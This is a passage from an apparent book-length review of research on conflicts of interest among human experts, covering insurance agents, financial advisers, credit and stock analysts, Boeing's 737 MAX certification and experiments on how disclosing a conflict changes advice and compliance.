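Anagol and colleagues worked through an example for a 35-year-old man. One endowment-type policy cost 15,140 rupees a year for ten years and then paid him 137,782 rupees. If he died during that time, his family would get 200,000 rupees plus bonuses. A term policy from the same insurer cost 3,409 rupees a year and paid 2,050,000 rupees on death. The man could buy the term policy and put the remaining 11,731 rupees a year into government savings certificates at 8 percent interest. With each deposit made at the end of the year, he would then have

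11,731 × (1.08¹⁰ − 1) / 0.08 ≈ 169,942 rupees

This is 23 percent more cash, with about ten times the life cover. Agents often dismissed term insurance by saying that a customer who survived would have "wasted" the premiums, whereas whole life guaranteed at least his money back. In this example, whole life would return less than the 151,400 rupees he paid in ten premiums.

The agent earns far more from selling the more expensive policy. In one partnership between a bank and an insurer, first-year commissions could reach 35 percent of the premium on whole life policies and 25 percent on term policies. If those rates applied to the two policies above, the agent would earn about 5,300 rupees from the whole life policy and 850 from the term policy.

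Some customers may want a policy that penalises them for failing to save. To rule this out, the researchers had testers say they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Before the researchers added this statement, all of the first two dozen agents recommended a whole life or endowment policy. Afterwards, only 9 percent recommended term insurance.

The full study involved 594 visits in Chennai and 229 in Ahmedabad, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation. In one experiment, the researchers randomly varied both what the tester needed and which product he said he preferred. Agents responded as much to a mistaken preference as to the real need. They followed the mistaken preference even when the suitable product would have paid them more.

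This seems odd for someone who is chasing commissions, but an agent earns nothing unless the customer buys:

expected commission = chance of a sale × commission on that sale

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent who agrees with a mistaken customer has a 60 percent chance of earning a 2,000-rupee commission, while one who corrects him has a 20 percent chance of earning 5,000. Agreeing earns 1,200 rupees on average, and correcting him earns 1,000. Commissions can therefore reward agreeing with customers as well as selling expensive products, and an adviser may give bad advice even when good advice would pay a larger commission per sale.

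### Disclosure on one product

From July 1, 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which combine life cover with an investment in shares. Anagol and colleagues (2017) compared visits to agents just before and after that date. Once the rule took effect, agents became much less likely to propose unit-linked policies and instead recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that agents did not have to disclose.

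A comparison over time can pick up other changes. For example, each agent sold for a single insurer, and some may have been following new instructions from their insurer about what to sell. But if the agents were reacting to the rule, as seems likely, they must have expected customers to dislike hearing about the commission. They acted knowingly in that sense, though this doesn't mean they thought whole life was a bad product.

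Testers who seemed less knowledgeable were more likely to get the wrong recommendation, much as mothers without medical training had more caesareans. This too suggests that some agents could have given better advice. Others may not have known better, though they probably sold the same policies. In their 2017 version, Anagol and colleagues used a survey of agents to examine how far limited product knowledge, as well as commissions, explained the poor advice.

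Competition might help. According to the 2013 version, testers who said they had already spoken to another agent got better advice. This finding deserves less weight than the others because the published paper's abstract omits it.

### What advisers buy for themselves

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied the personal investments of a large sample of Canadian advisers and found that they typically invested their own money the way they told clients to. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were −3 percent a year, about the same as their clients'.

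Linnainmaa and colleagues report that advisers kept investing their own money in expensive funds after they left the industry, when they had no clients left to convince. This suggests that they hadn't bought the funds just so they could tell clients they owned them. Some may simply have left old investments where they were, which makes this evidence a little weaker. Still, it is hard to see why someone who knew the funds were poor would have bought so many.

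Some of the bad advice was insincere. An earlier version of the work, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reports that advisers sometimes made trades for clients that served only the adviser's interests. It also traces most of the differences in what advisers earned to differences in their beliefs, so the advisers who cost their clients the most were largely those who believed in costly investing.

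That finding is about differences between advisers, so it would miss any bias they all share because of how they are paid. The studies that compared auditors with one another have the same limitation.

### The securitisation managers' homes

Before the American housing crash, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a business known as securitisation. One popular explanation of the financial crisis was that people in this business saw the danger but were earning too much to stop. If they foresaw a crash in house prices, they had good reason to sell their own homes or put off buying.

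Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the home purchases and sales of mid-level managers in securitisation from 2004 to 2006. On average, the managers neither timed the market nor showed caution, and some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. This is good evidence against the idea that most of them secretly expected a crash.

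A home is a less exact test of belief than an investment account. People buy houses because they have children or a new job, and a manager with doubts about prices may still need somewhere to live. A manager could also have knowingly sold bad loans and still bought a house with confidence, because she could expect particular borrowers to default without expecting house prices to fall across the country. According to the working-paper abstract, if securitisation led to lax screening of risky borrowers, the average manager did not expect this to cause problems in the wider housing market.

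A preliminary version from 2012 reports that real estate lawyers did better in their own home transactions than the securitisation managers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the managers' stake on their judgment, because lawyers who handle property also earn money from a busy housing market, and they may have known more about local prices or had different reasons for moving.

### Where a sincere belief comes from

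The Canadian advisers and the American managers mostly seem to have believed what their work implied. Money may still have influenced them, because an incentive can produce a sincere belief. An adviser who earns more from active funds has a reason to remember the managers who beat the market and to look for faults in research that favours index funds. After some years she may believe her own sales talk, and she may still believe it after she leaves the job.

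Training could produce the same belief without any such effort. New advisers learn about funds from their employers and colleagues, and may accept what they hear. The belief may also have come before the job. Someone who thinks that index funds are sensible and that nobody can reliably pick winners is unlikely to want a career recommending active funds, and a firm that sells them is unlikely to hire her. Securitisation may likewise have attracted people who were optimistic about housing.

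Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following people through their careers. If selection is the main cause, future advisers should own expensive funds before they join. If training is the main cause, their investments should change soon after they join, whether they earn a salary or a commission. If commissions have a direct effect, people with similar earlier beliefs and the same training should behave differently depending on how they are paid. Evidence that advisers invest as they advise, even after leaving, is compatible with all three explanations. Experiments by Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues on the timing of a bonus make a direct effect plausible, but they don't measure its size over a career.

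A firm that profits from expensive funds also has a reason to hire people who believe in them and to teach its other employees that they are worth the price. The firm could then give biased advice even if no adviser's own commission changed her mind. Australia and the United Kingdom announced bans on commissions for independent financial advisers, to take effect in 2012. Such a ban removes one reason for bad advice, but advisers who already believe in expensive funds may keep recommending them.

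### A duty to act in the client's interest

In the United States, only some financial advisers have had a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interest ahead of their own. The Department of Labor tried to extend this duty to brokers who handle retirement accounts. It proposed a rule in April 2015 and issued the final version a year later, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

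Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied the rule's effect on variable annuities, which insurers sell as retirement products and whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling the more expensive annuities. The researchers estimate that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

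Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent. Sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19 percent, from $32 billion to $26 billion, so a general loss of interest in the product can't fully explain the drop. The rule was not yet final, but brokers and insurers were apparently already preparing for it.

Some of this probably came from brokers who had known that cheaper products were better for their clients. But Egan and colleagues found that insurers also made low-expense annuities more widely available relative to expensive ones, which can improve what clients buy even if no broker changes her mind. The threat of a lawsuit may work similarly, since a firm that fears liability can stop offering a product, even through brokers who sincerely like it. A legal duty may therefore reduce sincere bad advice more than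 its effect on individual consciences would suggest. It would probably help less if every firm in the market shared the mistaken belief and could defend it in court as normal practice.

The researchers conclude that, under conservative assumptions, investors were better off, though this result depends on the economic model used. The sales figures compare one year with the next, so other events over that period may have contributed to the change.

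*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares American states where courts impose a fiduciary duty under common law with states where they don't. Using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which begin paying an income at a later date, it estimates that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point, or about $250 a year on $100,000. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16 percent.

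Supporters of fiduciary duty argue that it makes distorted advice more expensive to give, while opponents say it only adds fixed costs, such as compliance, without improving advice. Either effect would lead fewer firms to enter the market, and either could raise returns, since higher fixed costs might drive out firms that gave poor advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore built a model to separate the two effects, and found evidence of both. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving advice, but this result depends on the model and goes beyond the laws they observed.

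The loss of firms may still matter to people who would not buy a retirement product unless somebody sold them one. "Men do not insure of their own free will," the journalist Burton Hendrick wrote of American life insurance in 1906, in a passage that Anagol and colleagues quote. With fewer sellers, some people may never buy an annuity and so would not benefit from the better average return.

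## Promotion, future jobs and loyalty to an employer

An adviser who sells an annuity knows what commission she will earn and when she will get it. A promotion or a better job may come years after the judgments that helped lead to it, and usually nobody tells the expert which ones helped. A stock analyst, for example, may never find out whether an optimistic forecast helped her career.

Such a vague reward can bias a profession even if nobody in it responds to the reward, because career stakes work partly through who gets hired, promoted and kept. Suppose that half of all junior analysts are optimistic by temperament and half are cautious, and that each year the leading firms hire 4 percent of the optimists and 2 percent of the cautious ones. Two-thirds of the firms' recruits will be optimists, even though no analyst has changed her mind.

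### Which analysts get ahead

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings. Investors want those forecasts to be accurate, but optimistic ones help the house sell shares and win business from the companies, such as underwriting (organising the sale of new shares).

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) used the records of about 12,000 American analysts from 1983 to 2000 to examine which forecasts helped an analyst's career. They had no data on the analysts' pay, so they tracked moves between the ten most prestigious brokerage houses and the rest. They gave each analyst two scores over three years. One compared her accuracy with that of others who covered the same companies, and the other measured how often her forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts.

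In a typical year, 2.7 percent of experienced analysts at lesser houses moved up to a top one. The most accurate tenth were about 41 percent more likely than other analysts to move up. But among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were about 90 percent more likely to move up, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. They were also less likely to drop from a top house to a lesser one. The estimates are too imprecise to show that optimism helped more than accuracy did. Unusually pessimistic analysts faced no clear penalty.

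Optimistic forecasts seemed to protect analysts' careers more, and inaccurate forecasts seemed to hurt them less, when the analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had recently underwritten. Inaccuracy also hurt their careers less after 1995, during the stock market boom. The statistical evidence for these differences is weaker than for the main result.

Optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that employers wanted, such as the skill that Hong and Kubik suggest it may take to write a convincing optimistic report. Hong and Kubik also can't tell from their data whether the analysts believed their forecasts, but they cite press accounts of one case in which an employer seems to have selected an analyst who was already optimistic. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch who relied on valuation models, could not accept the projections that technology companies' managers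 gave him. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who had no training in finance and reportedly found the projections easier to accept. If those accounts are right, Merrill got more optimistic research without having to change anyone's opinion.

The rating agency Moody's seems to have penalised pessimistic analysts rather than rewarded optimistic ones. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) followed 177 Moody's analysts who rated corporate bonds between 2002 and 2011. Accurate analysts were more likely to be promoted. But analysts who more often downgraded companies when Standard & Poor's did not, or who gave lower ratings than a statistical model predicted, were about 30 percent less likely to be promoted, and their accuracy did not explain the difference.

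Some of the penalised downgrades were probably among the most useful. When a downgrade causes a company's share price to fall sharply, it usually contains information that investors didn't have. Analysts whose downgrades caused the sharpest falls were between 36 and 53 percent less likely to do well the following year. A company that Moody's had downgraded was also about 50 percent more likely to get a new analyst. The new analysts were no more lenient than the old ones, so the change did not directly lead to a better rating, but other analysts may have noticed that a colleague had lost a client after a downgrade.

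An inexperienced analyst may have reason to keep an unusual opinion to herself, even a favourable one. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. She could protect herself by keeping her forecasts close to the consensus, whatever she privately thought.

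### Leaving to work for a company she has judged

An expert's next employer is sometimes the company under review. According to an early count in The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy*, 129 analysts at the three largest rating agencies had gone to work for companies they had helped to rate since January 2006. Critics call this movement a revolving door and worry that analysts will go easy on companies they hope to join.

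*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) looked at credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, and those ratings became less informative about the companies' credit. The same analysts showed no sign of inflating other companies' ratings, so they weren't lenient in general. But the comparison can't rule out that some analysts sincerely admired a company, and so both rated it highly and wanted to work there.

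Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found similar bias in stock analysts' earnings forecasts, share price targets and recommendations in the year before they joined a company they covered.

*Career concerns of banking analysts* examines analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later employ them. For a possible future employer, an analyst's first forecast of the year tended to be relatively optimistic and her last relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast helps the bank because its results are then more likely to beat expectations. Admiration for the bank is a less convincing explanation here, because it should have made both forecasts optimistic. The analysts with the strongest bias were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. At least some of them probably biased their forecasts deliberately.

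### When a future job rewards rigour

An employer may also want to hire someone who is good at her job. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 Moody's analysts who rated securities backed by mortgages and other assets between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27 percent left for a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so Kempf could measure how accurate each analyst had been. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78 percent more likely to get a job at one of these banks.

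The banks may just have picked talented people who would have been accurate anyway. To test whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more careful, Kempf compared each analyst's work when that prospect was better and when it was worse. Analysts' work improved when banks suddenly had more positions to fill, and it also seemed to improve when other analysts who had started in the same year, but rated different products, were leaving for banks. A rise of one standard deviation in an analyst's chance of getting a bank job improved her accuracy by 38 to 44 percent.

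Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Optimism did not improve an analyst's overall chances of being hired, but optimism about one bank's securities did improve the analyst's chances of being hired there. Like the studies of auditors' fees, Kempf's study would miss any leniency that all the analysts shared. This is a serious limitation because inflated ratings of these securities contributed to the financial crisis.

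Lawyers at the SEC often leave to join law firms that defend clients against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher on all three measures. For example, the SEC collected 28 percent more in damages in cases handled by lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation than in cases handled by those who joined one at the median.

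The simplest way for a lawyer to go easy on a possible employer would be never to bring the case, but deHaan and colleagues had no data on cases the SEC dropped. They also found some leniency, though only on some measures, among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on these moves inconclusive.

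A tough prosecutor can still have poor judgment. If law firms like to recruit feared prosecutors, a prosecutor can improve her job prospects by asking for large damages whether or not the case deserves them, which could harm innocent executives.

### Why the two effects can coexist

An earlier draft, Kempf (2017), suggests that these studies disagree because they look at different groups of people. Researchers tend to find leniency when they study people who dealt directly with their future employer, and rigour when they study everyone who moved into the industry, most of whom joined a company they had not recently judged.

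The reason can be put as a simple comparison. Let *a* be the amount by which a lenient judgment raises an expert's chance of a job with the company she is judging, and *b* the amount by which it lowers her chance of an equally good job anywhere else, including promotion where she is. Leniency helps her career when

*a* > *b*

A company makes *a* larger if it is likely to hire the expert and knows who made the judgment. Other employers make *b* larger if they can check her record and care about accuracy. In Kempf's draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating as a bank whose products they were rating, which favours rigour.

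But an analyst who rates dozens of securities can favour one bank without much harm to her average accuracy. For her few ratings of that bank, *b* is close to zero, even if her reputation depends on the rest. She can therefore rate most companies carefully and the bank she hopes to join generously, which is consistent with both sets of findings.

This makes a narrow rule more attractive than a broad one. Kempf argues that forbidding analysts to join banks in general would remove a reason to work hard, whereas forbidding them to join a company they had recently rated would weaken that incentive less. In 2010, Congress chose a rule milder than either ban, requiring rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company she helped to rate and to review her earlier ratings of it.

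### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The comparison looks very different for someone who already works for the company she is judging. The company decides her pay and promotion, so *a* can be large, and few outsiders will ever see how good her judgment was.

Boeing employees were in this position when they certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees for some certification work because it lacks the staff to do it all. It used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported to it. Under an arrangement that Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. These "authorised representatives" had a duty to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries.

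Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The final report of the House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in September 2020, described heavy pressure to keep the programme on schedule and avoid costs. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, which gave managers a reason to resist anything that made the aircraft look unfamiliar. The authorised representatives would not have paid the discount themselves, but they worked for managers who had to worry about it.

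Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, and a whistleblower gave the committee the results. Thirty-nine percent reported potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure on these employees.

The survey probably missed some of the problem, because an engineer whose opinion had shifted to suit her employer might sincerely say she felt no pressure.

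### Biased, silent or overruled

When the FAA receives an approval from one of these engineers, it can't tell whether she believes the design is safe. She may have a sincere but biased opinion, have doubts that she keeps from the regulator, or have objected and lost the argument to a manager. The House committee's report contains evidence on all three possibilities.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds, as FAA guidance allowed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. The committee criticised Boeing for withholding this result from the FAA. Some engineers who knew of the test may have kept it quiet, but others may have persuaded themselves, through the kind of motivated reasoning Kunda described, that one slow response in a simulator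 was weak evidence of how trained airline pilots would react.

The committee found clearer cases of people not reporting concerns to the regulator. Authorised representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, problems that later contributed to both crashes. They did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate changes. They had judged these risks correctly, so teaching them about unconscious bias would have helped them little. Some may have feared for their careers, while others may have trusted colleagues who told them the matter was under control.

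FAA managers also overruled sound judgments by their own specialists. The specialists thought that the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from debris if an engine broke apart, but the managers sided with Boeing. Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists, who may give too much weight to their own subject. But if an agency publishes only its final decision, outsiders can't judge whether the reasons were good.

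A protected way to report concerns can help an engineer who is keeping quiet about one. It doesn't help an engineer whose judgment is biased, because she has no concern to report, so someone without her stake needs to examine the same evidence. That second opinion may not help a specialist whose manager can overrule both her and the second reviewer. It would help more to send her written objection, with the manager's reasons for rejecting it, to whoever has the final say.

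Written opinions can also help to distinguish specialists whose judgment was biased from those who kept their doubts to themselves. If specialists record their views before managers discuss a design, an investigator can later see whether they had doubts. The record is less trustworthy if those managers read it and also decide on promotions, because a cautious employee will censor what she writes. Sending the record directly to the regulator would reduce that problem.

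In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which mostly addresses manufacturers silencing or pressuring the people they select to do certification work for the FAA. It let the FAA approve or reject these people, barred manufacturers from stopping them talking to the FAA, and introduced fines for supervisors who interfere with them. FAA approval might keep out someone unqualified or too eager to please, but an approved engineer still works for Boeing and may still come to see a close question as Boeing does.

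The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through employees' salaries and layoff rankings.

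## What disclosing a conflict does to advice

Few passengers on the 737 MAX can have known that Boeing's own employees had certified parts of the aircraft. Disclosure is supposed to solve this kind of problem by telling people who rely on an expert's judgment that the expert has a conflict of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that nearly every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure, and that some include nothing else. Disclosure takes little effort and lets the expert keep her stake.

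A client who learns of her adviser's commission has the difficult task of working out how far it has distorted the advice and correcting for it. Disclosure protects her only if she can do this and if it doesn't make the advice itself worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, sets out these conditions and describes two experiments in which disclosure failed to meet them.

### Guessing the value of coins

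Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the first experiment in 2005. They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, and earned up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, and they then sent an estimator a written suggestion.

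Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and a note on the form told the estimator this. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for an excess of more than $5. In half of the conflicted groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser earned more if the guess was high. The other half received no such note.

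Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and could earn up to $2 more if it was accurate. The averages were:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser paid for high guesses, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
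| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4.00. Estimators took more off the advice than they did without disclosure, but too little to make up for the increase:

rise in guess = extra exaggeration − extra discount = $4.00 − $2.67 = $1.33

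With disclosure, estimators earned about a fifth less and advisers earned about a quarter more. Both differences fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the increases in advisers' suggestions and estimators' errors are significant.

Oddly, the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, since the jars held $18.16 on average. People tended to underestimate the coins, and inflated advice brought their guesses closer to the true value. Estimators still lost money because their individual guesses were further off, perhaps because some trusted the advice and others overreacted to the warning. The researchers also recalculated everyone's earnings, replacing each jar's true value with the estimate of advisers who were paid for accuracy. Estimators then earned $1.42 with disclosure and $1.89 without, a statistically significant difference. This check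 is sensible, but it measures accuracy against those advisers' mistaken estimates instead of the real values.

### Guessing house prices

The researchers' next experiment used house prices, which people can judge better than the value of a jar of coins. In the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), estimators guessed what houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Cain's dissertation gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same study. It had 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four houses. Advisers knew each house's tax valuation and the recent prices of similar homes nearby. Those who had to disclose their conflict wrote the disclosure by hand so that estimators would notice it.

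The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers privately thought they were worth about $203,000, but suggested $236,000 when they did not have to disclose the conflict and $255,000 when they did. Estimators guessed $221,000 without disclosure and $230,000 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. But estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house with disclosure, a statistically significant drop. Discounting the advice moved estimators closer to the sale prices in this experiment, but they still did worse with disclosure than without it.

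Disclosure hardly changed conflicted advisers' private estimates in either experiment. The advisers must have known they were exaggerating, so their exaggeration is closer to corruption than to self-serving bias, even though the rules of the game allowed it. The experiments therefore show that disclosure can make an expert's advice less faithful to her sincere judgment, but they give no evidence that it distorts that judgment any further.

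### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the warned listener to discount her advice, so she inflates it to compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she wants the estimator to guess $22. If she expects him to take off $2, she suggests $24, and if she thinks a disclosure will raise the discount to $5, she suggests $27. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that this doesn't make much sense for a purely selfish adviser, who should have exaggerated as much as she could before the disclosure. It makes more sense for an adviser who had been holding back.

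The other explanation is moral licensing, the claimed tendency to behave worse after behaving well. An adviser who has disclosed her conflict may feel that she has done her duty and that a listener who ignores the warning is responsible for the consequences.

Two smaller studies in the 2011 paper tested these explanations separately. In one, many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less. The smaller group apparently thought a warned listener would ignore an obviously inflated figure. In the other study, participants considered it less unethical to mislead someone if a disclosure came first. This supports licensing, although opinions about ethics are weaker evidence than behaviour.

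Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers did not expect disclosure to make much difference to how listeners reacted, and they did not find deception more acceptable after a disclosure. Advisers who don't expect listeners to discount their advice more heavily have no reason to exaggerate to compensate, so strategic exaggeration may depend on what advisers believe about their listeners.

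### Why listeners discount too little

Even a blunt warning may not stop a suggested number from influencing someone. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone who was trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

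A client who wants to correct for a conflict also has to know how much to correct. If her adviser earns a commission, she may not know whether to allow for a slight bias or ignore the recommendation. She may even trust the adviser more because the disclosure seems honest. Consistent with this, Taha and Petrocelli (2015) found in *Disclosures About Disclosures* that people discounted conflicted advice more when the adviser also had to say that the law required the disclosure.

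A second opinion can help people discount conflicted advice. In the last study of the 2011 paper, people who received advice from one conflicted adviser took it more or less at face value, with or without disclosure. They gave it less weight when they could compare it with advice from someone who had no conflict. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if people knew both advisers' incentives, received both opinions at the same time, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A patient who gets a second opinion three weeks later would not meet the condition on timing.

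Listeners can also discount a conflicted expert's advice too much. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, object that research has often confounded disclosure with poor advice. A conflicted expert is sometimes right, and a listener who ignores her then is worse off. In a role-playing study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants imagined being patients and heard a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Those who also heard that the doctor would gain from it trusted him less and were less willing to see him again, although the recommendation was the same and no participant could tell whether it was good.

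### Pressure to comply

Patients in the role-playing study who heard the disclosure also said they would feel less comfortable refusing the treatment, because refusing might imply that the doctor was corrupt. This suggests disclosure could make people follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested whether people comply because they feel they should help an adviser who has told them what she stands to gain.

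In their first experiment, 120 pairs of strangers met beside a research truck in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair, the chooser, picked one of two lotteries and then rolled a die for a prize. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred lottery A, which offered much better prizes. The other person gave advice, and most of these advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B. The chooser saw all the prizes for both lotteries, so the adviser knew nothing useful that the chooser didn't.

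Among choosers with conflicted advisers, 42 percent picked the worse lottery when the adviser did not disclose the conflict, compared with 76 percent when the adviser did. Choosers whose advisers had recommended lottery B trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Later experiments varied the prizes, who made the disclosure and whether the adviser could watch the decision.

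| How the chooser learned of the conflict, and where she chose | Share choosing the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| From the adviser, choosing in front of the adviser | 71–77% |
| From the researchers, with the adviser's knowledge, choosing in front of the adviser | 60% |
| From the researchers, without the adviser's knowledge, choosing in front of the adviser | 43–53% |
| From the adviser, choosing in private | 42% |
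| No disclosure, choosing in front of the adviser | 21–42% |
| No disclosure, choosing in private | 12% |

Sah and colleagues conclude that most of the help choosers gave advisers was reluctant. In one experiment, 71 percent picked the worse lottery, B, in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict. After the adviser left and the researchers let the choosers change their minds, only 41 percent stayed with it. Generosity may explain some of the choices, since picking B gave the adviser a roll of either die, which was often worth more than the chooser gave up. But privacy should not have mattered so much if the choosers had complied gladly.

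The prizes were small, mostly snacks and gift cards. Disclosure had at least as large an effect when the researchers raised the top prize from $20 to $50, but someone who follows bad medical or financial advice to be polite can lose far more than that. A patient may also depend on her doctor for years, which could make it harder to refuse the doctor's advice than it was to refuse a stranger's beside a truck.

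The advisers' choices for themselves are weak evidence of moral licensing. Advisers who won a roll could privately choose either lottery as their own prize. Among those whose choosers had followed their advice and taken lottery B, 62 percent of advisers who had disclosed the conflict chose the better lottery, compared with 33 percent of those who had not. Perhaps those who had not disclosed it wanted to keep believing that their advice was reasonable. The same difference appeared in the next experiment but was not statistically significant.

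### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

None of these advisers could get rid of the conflict, but a doctor can usually turn down a gift. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether advisers would refuse a conflict if they had to disclose it.

They first repeated the earlier result with a new task. Advisers learned exactly how many of the 900 dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine dots. The person receiving advice earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the truth, and the adviser earned up to $10 if the estimate was too high. When advisers had no choice about this arrangement, disclosing it increased the average overstatement in their advice from 29 dots to 92.

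In the next experiment, advisers could choose between that kind of pay and a $5 reward for an accurate estimate. 63 percent chose the conflicted pay when the other person would not find out, but only 33 percent did when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high, compared with 62 without it, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent.

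Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason. People like to explain their choices in flattering terms, but these advisers also earned less on average than those who accepted the conflict. The advisers who accepted it did not exaggerate significantly more after disclosure, but there were only 48 of them in total, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced similar results. Without disclosure, 39 percent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory and 24 percent when it was voluntary. Everyone who refused the conflict under the voluntary rule chose to say so. The researchers told listeners when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. In ordinary life people often don't notice that a disclosure is missing, and a voluntary rule would then put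 less pressure on advisers.

Disclosure therefore seems to work better when it leads experts to turn down conflicts of interest than when it relies on listeners to correct for biased advice. This is less likely to work for auditors, who can't refuse payment from the companies they audit unless somebody else pays them. Advisers may also avoid disclosure while keeping their financial stake, as Indian insurance agents did when they switched to products whose commissions they didn't have to disclose.

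### Advisers with a reputation to protect

Most of these experiments gave advisers little reason to worry about their reputations. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added star ratings to a version of the coin-jar task. Clients chose between two advisers, received estimates for two jars, and picked a jar to keep. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose her, and another 50 cents if the client then picked jar A. Clients rated their adviser from one to five stars, and later clients could see the average.

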